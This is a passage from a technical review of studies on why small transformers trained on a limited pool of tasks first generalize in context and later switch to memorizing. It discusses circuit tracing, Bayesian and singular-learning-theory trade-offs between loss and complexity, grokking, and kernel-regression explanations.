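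Park and colleagues used two tests to tell which strategy a network uses. First, they measured how much worse its predictions became when they shuffled the context, which preserves the state frequencies but destroys the transitions. Second, they ran the network on a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables. Only a memorizing network's predictions should be closer to the training tables.

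Near the boundaries between strategies, a network's behavior was a blend of them. Park and colleagues fitted the network's predictions almost exactly in every setting with a weighted average of the four strategies. With 2⁶ chains, most of the weight moved from counting states to counting transitions, and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to memorizing from transitions. The weights, fitted using only the training chains, also predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including when its performance would get worse. A blend of outputs does not prove that the network contains separate circuits, since a single mechanism could produce intermediate predictions. Park and colleagues do have some preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training tables from the feedforward neurons of a network that was memorizing, but not from those of one that was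 generalizing from transitions.

Park and colleagues also made the network four times wider, and generalization from transitions then appeared only at 2¹⁰ chains, 16 times as many as before. They argue that a wider network memorizes faster, so the generalizing strategy is less likely to win. But a wider network can also store more, so the result fits the capacity explanation just as well. The result also conflicts with the image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, who found that wider networks learned the general method more readily.

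In another variation, Park and colleagues used chains with only two states, and generalization from transitions almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. They attribute this to how easily the network can store such small transition tables. However, a two-state chain has only two free parameters, so 2,048 chains cover the range of possible chains densely, and the memorizing and generalizing solutions make nearly the same predictions.

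### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues trained similar two-layer transformers on ten-state chains to find which components carry out each strategy. All the networks began by counting single states. With few chains, they went on to memorize, first from single-state frequencies and then gradually from transitions. With many chains, they abruptly learned to generalize from transitions. With an intermediate number, they did the same but later drifted into memorizing.

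Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so one can redraw the network as a graph in which each component receives a separate vector from every earlier one. Gibson and colleagues recorded these vectors for 512 sequences. They then ablated each connection in turn, replacing its vector with the average over all the sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with large effects as a draft circuit. To check it, they ablated all the other connections at once, then tried adding and removing single connections.

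The induction head generalizes from transitions. Its first attention layer copies to each position the state just before it. If the current state is 3, the second attention layer attends to the positions where the copied state is 3 and averages the states at those positions. These states all followed a 3, so the average gives their frequencies. In the traced network, most of this information passes through the first feedforward layer, which an induction head doesn't strictly need.

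Memorizing from transitions uses the same first step but a different second one. The second attention layer no longer searches for matches and attends to the whole sequence almost evenly. Gibson and colleagues describe the computation in three stages, which one can call encode, pool and decode:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

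The first feedforward layer encodes each pair of neighboring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into φ, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector because it identifies the chain. The second feedforward layer, ψ, decodes the task vector and the current state into probabilities for the next state. The decoder therefore has to contain the stored tables, or at least be able to produce them.

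The encoder must be nonlinear for this to work. If λ were a linear function of the pair, it would be one vector for the first state plus another for the second. The average over the sequence would then depend only on how often each state occurs and would lose the information about transitions.

Gibson and colleagues tested this interpretation by transplanting task vectors. While the network processed a sequence from chain A, they replaced the output of the second attention layer with the output that layer had produced on a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted the next state using B's table. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors and found that the vectors encoded which chain was likely to be the source rather than the transition frequencies. These results are good evidence that the circuit recognizes a stored task, as the memorizing solution requires.

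Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuits in a network trained on 32 chains and the generalizing circuits in one trained on 1,024. The tracing is less complete for the memorizing networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, which matter most for the threshold. In those networks, the traced circuit alone performed poorly, and restoring performance took many more connections. Transplanting task vectors still worked, so the general scheme seems to hold, but with additional interactions that the three-stage description leaves out.

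### The first threshold is a race

Gibson and colleagues distinguish two thresholds. Above the first, K₁\*, the network learns at some point in training to generalize from transitions. Above the second, K₂\*, it never goes back to memorizing.

They located K₁\* by measuring how strongly the second attention layer attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This score is high only when the network has an induction head. The score crossed their cutoff at about 94 chains, and few networks had intermediate values. Of 64 networks trained on the same chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

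At this threshold, the generalizing circuit competes with the circuit that memorizes from single-state frequencies. Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp split by their gate between circuits. In the simplest case, a number θ between 0 and 1 weights two circuits, *a* and *b*:

$$\hat{\pi} = \theta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Here π̂ₐ and π̂_b are the probabilities that the two circuits assign to the actual next state. Gradient descent moves θ in proportion to π̂ₐ − π̂_b. The gradient for circuit *a* contains the factor θ, and the gradient for *b* contains 1 − θ. These factors are equal at θ = 0.5, but the factor for *a* is nine times larger at θ = 0.9 and 99 times larger at θ = 0.99. The leading circuit therefore improves faster, which moves the gate further toward it, while the other almost stops learning. A gate can slow a circuit's learning even when plenty of error remains,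 whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model one circuit slows the other only by removing the error that both learn from.

Gibson and colleagues offer the gate as an intuition and do not derive it from the transformer's equations. Their evidence for a race comes mainly from two experiments that change how fast the circuits learn.

In one experiment they slowed the learning of only the generalizing circuit. They reduced the gradient that trains the first attention layer to attend to the previous state to a tenth of its size, without changing what the network computes from a given set of weights. An induction head depends on this attention, but memorizing from single-state frequencies does not. K₁\* roughly doubled. They had trained these networks ten times longer, so stopping too early does not alone explain the shift. Neither a lack of capacity nor a comparison of final losses can explain it, because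 the intervention left the network's size and the losses of all four strategies unchanged.

In the other experiment, they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from. The network learned a vector for each chain, and they added the correct one to the input of the second feedforward layer. This raised K₁\* about tenfold. A race between solutions predicts an increase, but this experiment is harder to interpret than the slowing experiment, and weaker evidence, because it changes more than speed. A network that receives the chain's identity can predict better early in the sequence than any memorizing solution that has to infer the identity from the sequence. It also has 64 additional trainable numbers per chain, which is a lot when a chain has only 90 free parameters.

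A network at the first threshold also appears to have room for more than twice as many chains as it is learning, which is another reason to doubt that capacity sets that threshold. Based on the dimensions that Gibson and colleagues report, their network has about 91,000 weights, while 94 chains have 8,460 free parameters in total. More directly, networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains eventually memorized them, after generalizing for a while. The share that the network could memorize began to fall only above roughly 2⁸ (256) chains.

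### The second threshold is an extrapolation

Gibson and colleagues argue that between K₁\* and a second threshold, K₂\*, networks generalize temporarily and then return to memorizing. Above K₂\*, they argue, generalization is permanent because limited capacity prevents the memorizing circuit from outperforming the induction head.

They could not observe K₂\* directly. At high K the training loss keeps declining slowly, and a network that still generalizes at the end of a run might have memorized in a longer one. So they measured how long each network took to start memorizing and looked for a value of K at which this time would become infinite. The clock started when the induction head appeared and stopped when the training loss fell below that of an ideal predictor that generalizes from transitions, which only a network that has memorized something can achieve. The delay was well described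 by

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

Under this formula, memorization starts about three times as late for a network trained on 3,500 chains as for one trained on 1,000. Compared with the same 1,000-chain network, it starts 36 times as late with 6,000 chains and 3,600 times as late with 6,900, and it never starts with more than 7,000.

Their second estimate comes from individual chains. They counted a chain as memorized if the network predicted it better than the ideal generalizing predictor did, by more than the small fluctuations they had seen in networks trained on unlimited chains. The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they extended each curve to estimate where it would level off. Above about 256 chains, this final share fell linearly as K grew. Extending the line to zero gave a threshold of about 5,000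 chains.

Both estimates extrapolate from finite runs to longer training times, and the second also extrapolates in K. Over the measurable range, a delay that grows steeply with K but stays finite could look much like one that becomes infinite at some K. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they track the same slow process in the same kind of network, so each only weakly confirms the other. It is plausible that memorization never returns above some K, but this remains a conjecture.

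A storage limit alone also would not explain the decline to zero. A network with room for 500 chains could memorize 500 out of 5,000, or 500 out of 50,000. The share would keep shrinking but never reach zero. For memorization to stop completely, a larger pool must make each chain harder to store or recognize, or reduce the benefit of storing it. Each chain supplies only 1/K of the training data, so memorizing one lowers the average loss by less as K grows, and at some point the gain may not outweigh the small weight decay that Gibson and colleagues used. They did not test this.

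### Where the bottleneck is

To learn what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the encode-pool-decode circuit. It receives pairs of neighboring states directly, encodes them with one feedforward network, averages the results into a task vector, and decodes that vector with a second feedforward network. It has no attention layers to search for matches, so it cannot form an induction head. They varied the length of the task vector and the depth of both networks, and searched for the largest K at which each version could still beat the ideal generalizing predictor on the training chains.

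A deeper encoder made almost no difference to the limit. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it about tenfold, from several thousand chains to a few hundred or fewer. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 components (a ten-state table has 100 entries). Recognizing a chain thus seems easier than representing many chains distinctly in a vector of limited length and turning each representation into the right table.

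The minimal model is better evidence for the kind of bottleneck than for its size. The full transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, but a minimal model with a decoder of that depth reaches its limit far below 7,000 chains. Each search also relied on runs of 400,000 steps, so a model that learns very slowly would look like one that lacks capacity. The regression results do not obviously fit this explanation either, because widening the larger regression network did not raise its threshold, as it should have if the width of the task vector were the main constraint there too.

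The minimal model also showed that memorizing and generalizing do not always require different circuits, because the encode-pool-decode circuit can implement either solution. When Gibson and colleagues trained the model on an unlimited supply of chains with a task vector of about 100 components or more, it generalized almost perfectly. The vector was wide enough to hold the transition frequencies of the context, and the decoder learned to read them out. With few chains, the model memorized even when the vector was wide enough to generalize, so which solution it learns depends on K as well as on width.

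Some of the apparent disagreement between experiments may come from measuring different thresholds. Nguyen and Reddy looked for the K at which a network first learns to copy from its context, which corresponds to K₁\*. Raventós and colleagues looked for the K above which further training no longer favors memorization, which is closer to K₂\*. That would explain why a race accounts for the first result so well, and why model size matters for at least the smaller network in the second. But this explanation is still a guess, because nobody has found both thresholds in the regression setting.

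### A parallel in diffusion models

Gibson and colleagues point out that diffusion models show a similar pattern. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The function that minimizes its training loss exactly would only reproduce training images, yet trained models generate new ones. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. The models produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs, *n*. They began to copy training images only after about 300*n* steps, which is around 300,000 steps with 1,024 photographs and almost 10 million with 32,768. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality when every update used the whole training set, so seeing each photograph less often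 does not fully explain why memorization takes longer with more photographs. They also describe a separate limit on the number of photographs, which depends on the model's size and above which the model lacks the capacity to memorize at all.

The parallel is closer in timing than in mechanism. Bonnaire and colleagues describe a single network that first learns a smooth approximation and much later adds the sharp details specific to the training images, rather than two competing circuits. The effect of model size also differs. Wider diffusion models learned both to generate and to memorize sooner, by the same factor, so the number of photographs at which the two times coincide hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters. In Park and colleagues' Markov chains, by contrast, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalized.

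## A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues predict a network's behavior from the two solutions alone, whereas the race and the capacity limit are both claims about the inside of a network. They model training as Bayesian inference about which solution to use. In this model, a more complex solution starts with a lower probability, and a solution gains probability as the training data support it. The generalizing solution is therefore more probable until the memorizing solution's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. A larger K delays this switch because it lengthens the table of stored tasks and reduces the advantage of having one.

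### Three settings on one scale

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings. In Balls & Urns, the urns contain balls of 8, 12 or 16 colors. The linear regression setting follows Raventós and colleagues. The classification setting follows Nguyen and Reddy, except that Wurgaft and colleagues add noise to every item, so the labeled copy in the context only resembles the target.

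The urn network has only one layer, so it cannot form an induction head, which requires two. At moderate K, it still generalizes first and memorizes later, like the networks in the other settings. Transience therefore does not require induction heads, which is one reason Wurgaft and colleagues look for an explanation that does not involve circuits.

To compare the settings, they place each network on a scale between the two solutions. Let *d* be the distance between two sets of predictions and *h* the network. The relative distance is

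$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, \text{gen}) - d(h, \text{mem})}{d(\text{gen}, \text{mem})}\right)$$

A network that matches the generalizing solution scores 0, and one that matches the memorizing solution scores 1. If the two solutions are 1 unit apart and the network is 0.3 from the generalizing one and 0.8 from the memorizing one, it scores 0.25. The score shows the network's relative position between the two solutions but not whether it is close to either, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the distances themselves.

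In all three settings, most combinations of K and training length gave networks close to either the memorizing or the generalizing solution, with a fairly narrow boundary between the two regions. Raising K at a fixed training length moved networks towards generalizing. At intermediate K, longer training moved them back towards memorizing.

### The odds of memorizing

The model that predicts this boundary is Bayesian at two levels. Within a sequence, each solution weighs the possible tasks, as in the formulas for the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Over the course of training, the model also weighs the two solutions against each other, and it predicts that the network's output will be a mixture of theirs:

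$$h_{\text{pred}} = \sigma(\eta)\, p_{\text{mem}} + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

Here σ is again the logistic function and η is the logarithm of the odds of memorizing over generalizing, so the two solutions have equal weight at η = 0. After *t* training steps on K tasks, the log odds are

$$\eta(t, K) = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(K) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

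The first term is the evidence for memorizing. ΔL(K) is the average loss of the generalizing solution on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing solution. It is almost always positive, and it shrinks as K grows because the two solutions become more alike. The factor γ*t*^(1−α) is the effective number of samples the network has learned from. It grows more slowly than it would for an ideal Bayesian learner, where it would be proportional to *t*. A neural network's loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with an excess proportional to 1/*t*^α. Wurgaft and colleagues measure how much the network has learned by summing this excess over all steps, which gives a total that grows as *t*^(1−α). If α were 0.5, a hundred times as many steps would provide only ten times as much evidence. The constant γ sets the scale and depends on things like batch size.

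The second term is the penalty for complexity. *C*_mem and *C*_gen are the complexities of the two solutions in bits, and β controls how steeply the penalty rises with them. The penalty does not depend on *t*, so it dominates early in training, until the evidence outweighs it.

The derivation is loose in places, so the formula is best judged by its predictions. For example, γ includes each solution's loss, which differs between the two solutions and changes with K, but Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a constant and fit it.

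### Complexity as file size

Wurgaft and colleagues base their measure of complexity on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they use an upper bound. They write each solution as a short Python program, add any stored numbers it needs, compress the bundle with each of four standard compression programs, and take the smallest compressed size. Only the memorizing solution's bundle grows with K, because it contains the table of training tasks.

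In the standard theory, a solution with a complexity of *C* bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−C). That would penalize memorizing far too heavily here. A table of 64 urns with 8 colors each, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes 16,384 bits before compression, so memorizing would start with odds of about 1 to 2^16,384. The exponent β changes the penalty from *C* to *C*^β bits. With an illustrative β of 0.5, the penalty would be 128 bits, which evidence from training could plausibly overcome. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β, their model penalized memorizing much more than the transformers did, and when they removed α, it memorized much too fast.

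### How well the formula predicts

The model has three free parameters: α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for each combination of setting, context length, task dimension and network width. They used 80% of the combinations of K and training length for fitting and the other 20% for testing. They did this for 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs.

The model's predictions were close to the transformers' outputs. They explained 97% of the variance on average in regression, matched the network's outputs 92% of the time in classification, and had a mean rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn setting. These averages cover all conditions, but Wurgaft and colleagues report an almost perfect match on the held-out ones too. The weight the model gave to memorizing also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the relative distance, which the fit had not used. The model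 has fewer parameters than the mixtures of strategies that Park and colleagues fitted, which need separate weights for every condition and so would need more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

The correlation with relative distance is the more impressive of these results. On training tasks, the two solutions make similar predictions once the context is long, so almost any mixture of them would match a well-trained network there. The held-out conditions also come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mainly test whether the formula interpolates well. Wurgaft and colleagues have so far applied the model only to sequences from the training tasks, and they leave for later work the extension to new tasks, where the choice of solution matters most.

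The model also does not cover the start of training. Its formula would imply that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, because the simpler solution has the higher prior. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only once some mixture of the two solutions describes the network reasonably well. This means the model can predict when a network will move from generalizing to memorizing, but it assumes that the network has already learned to generalize.

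### Why the delay grows faster than K

The network should switch from generalizing to memorizing when η = 0. Solving for the training time gives

$$t^{*}(K) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(K)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This time grows quickly with K because the complexity gap in the numerator increases, the loss advantage in the denominator shrinks, and the exponent is greater than 1. As an illustration, suppose α is 0.5 and doubling K raises the complexity gap by 50% and halves the loss advantage. The fraction triples, and since the exponent is 2, the switch takes nine times as long to happen.

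Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction in the urn setting. They trained networks with up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but needed 2 million for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The time to the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, and the formula matched it well for smaller numbers. But at the two largest numbers of urns where they saw a switch, the networks memorized more slowly than predicted.

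This result need not conflict with Nguyen and Reddy's finding that memorization time grows only as K^0.7, because the two studies timed different things. Nguyen and Reddy timed how long a feedforward network takes to learn labels from scratch, with no other solution available. Wurgaft and colleagues timed how long memorization takes to overtake a generalizing solution that already predicts well. The better that solution is, the less the model gains by replacing it.

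### Counting effective parameters

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights give the same predictions. They measure the complexity of the network's weights rather than that of a separate program.

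The measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the region has a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ = ¼. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, so 2λ can serve as an effective parameter count.

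This volume matters in Bayesian inference because the posterior probability of a solution is the total probability of all the weights that implement it. With *n* training samples, only weights whose average loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum keep much probability. Their volume is about *n*^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log *n*. Adding the loss itself gives the free energy of a solution, where ℓ is its average loss per sample and log is the natural logarithm:

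$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. If memorizing has a loss lower by Δℓ per sample and a complexity higher by Δλ, it becomes the more probable solution once *n*Δℓ > Δλ log *n*, or equivalently *n*/log *n* > Δλ/Δℓ.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose memorizing has a loss advantage of 0.01 per sample and a complexity gap of 50. At 10,000 samples, the advantage totals 100 and the complexity penalty is 50 × ln(10,000), or about 461, so generalizing is strongly favored. At 100,000 samples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is 576, so memorizing is favored. The two are equal at about 54,500 samples. If a larger pool of tasks halves the loss advantage to 0.005 and doubles the complexity gap to 100, the crossover moves to about 248,000 samples, 4.6 times later.

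Both formulas multiply a loss advantage by an amount of data and compare the result with a difference in complexity. In Wurgaft and colleagues' version, the complexity penalty is fixed and evidence accumulates more and more slowly. In this one, evidence accumulates at a steady rate and the penalty grows only logarithmically.

### Tracking regression networks through training

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on in-context regression for 150,000 steps. Every network started from the same weights. Each pool of training tasks contained all the tasks of the smaller pools, so the researchers could compare the networks on a task that all of them had seen.

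With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing solution. With 362 or more, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed there. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks were in between. The number of tasks needed to keep generalizing is far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, but their networks were deeper and narrower, and Carroll and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly.

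The loss on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Increasing the number of tasks eightfold delayed this minimum less than sixfold, which looks like slower than linear growth. However, the minimum marks when a network begins to move away from ridge regression, before memorizing takes over. Carroll and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50,000 steps, so early steps contributed less training than later ones.

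Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions at about 2,200 points in training, always on the same 512 sequences, to trace the path it took. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The second direction lined up with the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, although neither solution was an input to the analysis. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to memorizing, those trained on an intermediate number bent towards ridge regression on the way to memorizing, and those trained on many went straight to ridge regression. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth curves even from random drift. The researchers trust the bend because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

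Their explanation also requires that as K increases, the loss advantage of memorizing shrinks and the complexity of memorizing grows. The loss advantage did shrink. To estimate complexity, λ, they added small random disturbances to the weights of each fully trained network and measured how much its loss rose. With few tasks, the memorizing networks had a lower λ than ridge regression, which would explain why these networks never approached ridge regression. Their λ rose with K and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transience begins.

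Above 32 tasks, however, λ stopped rising, whereas the complexity gap in the toy example doubled. A longer delay in this range would therefore have to come from the shrinking loss advantage alone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks in this range only approximate the memorizing solution. The estimates for the networks with the fewest tasks had also not fully settled. Above the threshold, no network memorizes, so the claim that memorizing is much more complex there could not be tested.

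### Grokking goes the other way

Grokking, the late change from memorizing to generalizing, is the reverse of transience. In the usual experiment, a network trains on a fixed part of the table for addition modulo a prime number, and gets the rest right only long after it has memorized that part.

In regression, the memorizing solution has lower loss but the generalizing solution is simpler, so the outcome depends on the amount of data. In grokking, both solutions have nearly zero training loss, so only complexity favors one over the other, and the generalizing solution is simpler. The same preference for simplicity can therefore lead to generalization at the beginning of training in regression and at the end in grokking.

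The free-energy formula explains the end of grokking better than its start. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution has the lower free energy at any sample size, so a Bayesian learner should not memorize first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not account for decreases in complexity, though they think smaller terms omitted from the formula could explain them.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, avoid the problem by separating two questions. The local learning coefficient (λ) determines which solution is statistically preferred, and the optimizer determines when the network reaches it. In two-layer networks trained on modular addition, they found that estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalization. But they warn against treating training time as sample size,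 because grokking happens on a fixed dataset, where *n* never changes. Doing so is easier to defend for in-context learning experiments, where every step uses new sequences, but it still assumes that gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian inference.

The evidence that free energy predicts timing is weak so far. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53 and examined the 168 that grokked. The change in free energy was related in the expected direction to how long they took to grok, but it explained little of the variation. In a second type of network, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called that experiment inconclusive.

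### What the trade-off leaves out

The trade-off account's most serious gap is that it leaves out circuits and learning speeds. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled the first threshold in Markov chains by slowing the learning of one attention pattern, which changes neither the solutions' losses nor their program lengths. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could fit this result only if its constants were refitted afterwards. The formula also has no term for the random seed, and at the boundary it predicts a mixture of the two solutions, whereas Kirsch and colleagues found two separate clusters of runs.

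Wurgaft and colleagues accept that they do not explain how gradient descent carries out the trade-off. They reply that their theory identifies the forces behind the competition, which theories of competing circuits assume, and that it does so across settings with different circuits. This is a fair defense of the model as a summary of behavior, but the model would fit equally well under several mechanisms, so it cannot help us choose between them. The mixture it fits need not involve two separate solutions, since Turnbull and Simon explain the same change as a single solution becoming more complex.

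Another weakness is that the effect of the complexity measure depends on the fitted β. When Wurgaft and colleagues used wider feedforward layers, the networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. They suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. This is plausible, but the model did not predict it, and the same pattern would appear if wider networks just had more room to store tasks.

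The complexity measure failed in three classification conditions. At low K, the transformers memorized even though memorizing had almost no loss advantage and the two programs compressed to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five in those conditions only. They argue, reasonably, that remembering a few items is easier for a transformer than learning to copy, but file size does not capture this difference.

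They say a crucial limitation is the assumption that program length is linked to difficulty for a transformer, and they suggest replacing program length with a measure of effective parameters, such as the one Carroll and colleagues use. That measure reflects what is complex for a particular network, but nobody can calculate it for a solution that the network has not reached.

Both theories also predict too much memorization. With enough data, memorizing should win at any finite K because of its lower training loss. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is not what they see, since their networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression. They consider four possible reasons:

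- The network may lack the capacity to approximate the memorizing solution well enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. On the other hand, 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 numbers, about a thousandth of the number of weights.
- Training may have been too short. But near the threshold, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, which left plenty of time for a change.
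- The network may lose its ability to change. Estimates of λ fell late in training at every K, at very roughly the point where transience stops. In a similar transformer, many internal weights had collapsed to zero during such a fall.
- Gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian rule, in which case there is no reason to expect memorization at every K.

They reach no firm conclusion. Wurgaft and colleagues reply instead that memorization is still under way at high K and only needs more time. They note that relative distance kept rising slowly in their own regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks.

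Their networks did not always behave as this reply requires. With a constant learning rate, many seemed to level off before they had fully memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to sampling methods that find the best state only if the temperature falls slowly, and they found that gradually lowering the learning rate could bring networks closer to the predicted path. In regression, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but failed when it took 5,000, and in longer runs some networks leveled off anyway.

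## One solution learned from simple to complex

Turnbull and Simon argue that there is only one solution, rather than the two separate ones that the race and trade-off explanations assume. In their account, a network trained on a fixed pool of tasks is always learning the memorizing solution, but it learns the simplest parts first, and for a while those parts together approximate ridge regression.

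They develop this idea for in-context linear regression, using a model simple enough that they can predict its behavior largely on paper.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose each task is a single number and the pool contains only +1 and −1. Let *S* be the sum of *x_i y_i* over the context. The squared errors of the two tasks differ only through *S*, so the formulas for the two solutions reduce to

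$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \frac{S}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The first is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The second is nearly a straight line in *S*, because if the inputs have variance 1, their squares always sum to close to N in a long context.

For a context of 16 examples with noise variance 0.25, from a new task of 0.5, *S* will be about 8. The memorizing solution then predicts 1.00 and ridge regression predicts 0.49. The straight line that best fits the memorizing solution's S-shaped curve over the training sequences predicts 0.44. A model that had learned only this straight-line part would therefore get the new task nearly right, although it had trained only on +1 and −1. As it learned the bends in the curve, its prediction would move towards 1.

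The line must be the best fit over the training data, not the tangent at *S* = 0, which would predict 32. Turnbull and Simon warn more generally that a truncated Taylor series of either solution gives the wrong weight to each part.

### Why the simple parts come first

The model they analyze is kernel regression, which predicts the target of a new sequence *z* from its similarity to the *n* training sequences:

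$$\hat{f}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, k(z, z_j)$$

The kernel *k* is a fixed measure of similarity, and training sets only the weights *a_j*. For suitable kernels, this is equivalent to training only the output layer of an extremely wide two-layer network, with the first layer fixed at its random starting weights. Such a model cannot change how it represents its input (feature learning), so it cannot form an induction head.

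A kernel splits any function into components, called eigenfunctions, and assigns an eigenvalue λ_i to each. After *n* training sequences, the model has on average learned this fraction of component *i*:

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \zeta}$$

The number ζ is the same for all components and falls as *n* grows. When ζ is 0.1, the model has learned 91% of a component with eigenvalue 1, but only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. When ζ has fallen to 0.001, it has learned 99.9% of the first and 91% of the second. The fractions for all components add up to at most *n*, so components with large eigenvalues use up the early data even if the function to be learned does not contain them.

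Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two sequences and the angle between them. For these kernels, eigenvalues fall as polynomial degree rises, where degree is the number of input values that a component multiplies together. They have no general proof of their approximation for the components, but it closely matched numerically computed components for four kernels on 25,600 sequences.

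### From the average task to the training tasks

The components of the memorizing solution that matter all multiply the new input by some function of the context. Those of even degree drop out by symmetry. This leaves the following sequence, where a "context sum" is the sum of *y_i x_i* over the examples:

| Degree | What the main component multiplies | Statistic of the pool | Effect on the prediction |
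|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new input alone | Mean | Uses the average training task |
| 3 | The new input and one context sum | Covariance | Estimates the task from the context |
| 5 | The new input and two context sums | Third cumulant | Starts to favor the training tasks |
| 7 | The new input and three context sums | Fourth cumulant | Favors them more precisely |

The degree-1 component ignores the examples, so it gives the same answer for every task. The degree-3 component is the one that generalizes. For a pool centered on zero and equally spread in all directions, with inputs of variance 1 and little noise, it estimates the task as

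$$\hat{w}_3 \approx \frac{1}{N + d + 1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

where *d* is the number of coefficients in a task. Each *y_i* contains the product of the true task and *x_i*, so the sum is about N times the true task. Ridge regression uses the same sum but multiplies it by the matrix (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹, which corrects for the inputs' happening to point more in some directions than in others. In a long context this happens less, and the matrix is close to 1/N times the identity.

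The approximation improves slowly. On average, the degree-3 component recovers a fraction N/(N + *d* + 1) of the true task, which is 64% for eight coefficients and 16 examples and 96% for three coefficients and 96 examples. Not everything above degree 3 is memorization, because a degree-5 component recovers some of the remainder by making a first correction for uneven inputs. With eight coefficients and 16 examples, it adds another 21%.

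A kernel needs about N²d²/2 sequences to learn the degree-3 component, because there are roughly that many degree-2 components with larger eigenvalues. For N = 16 examples and d = 8 coefficients, this is about 8,200 sequences. The degree-2 components contribute nothing to the answer, but the kernel has to rule them out first.

### How more tasks weaken memorization

The statistics in the table are cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean of the pool. The second is the covariance, which measures how widely the tasks spread in each direction and whether their coefficients vary together. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures whether extreme tasks are more or less common than in a Gaussian with the same spread. Each cumulant contains only information that the earlier ones don't. The pool of +1 and −1 has mean 0,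 variance 1 and third cumulant 0. Its fourth cumulant is −2, because the average of *w*⁴ is 1 and a Gaussian with the same variance would give 3.

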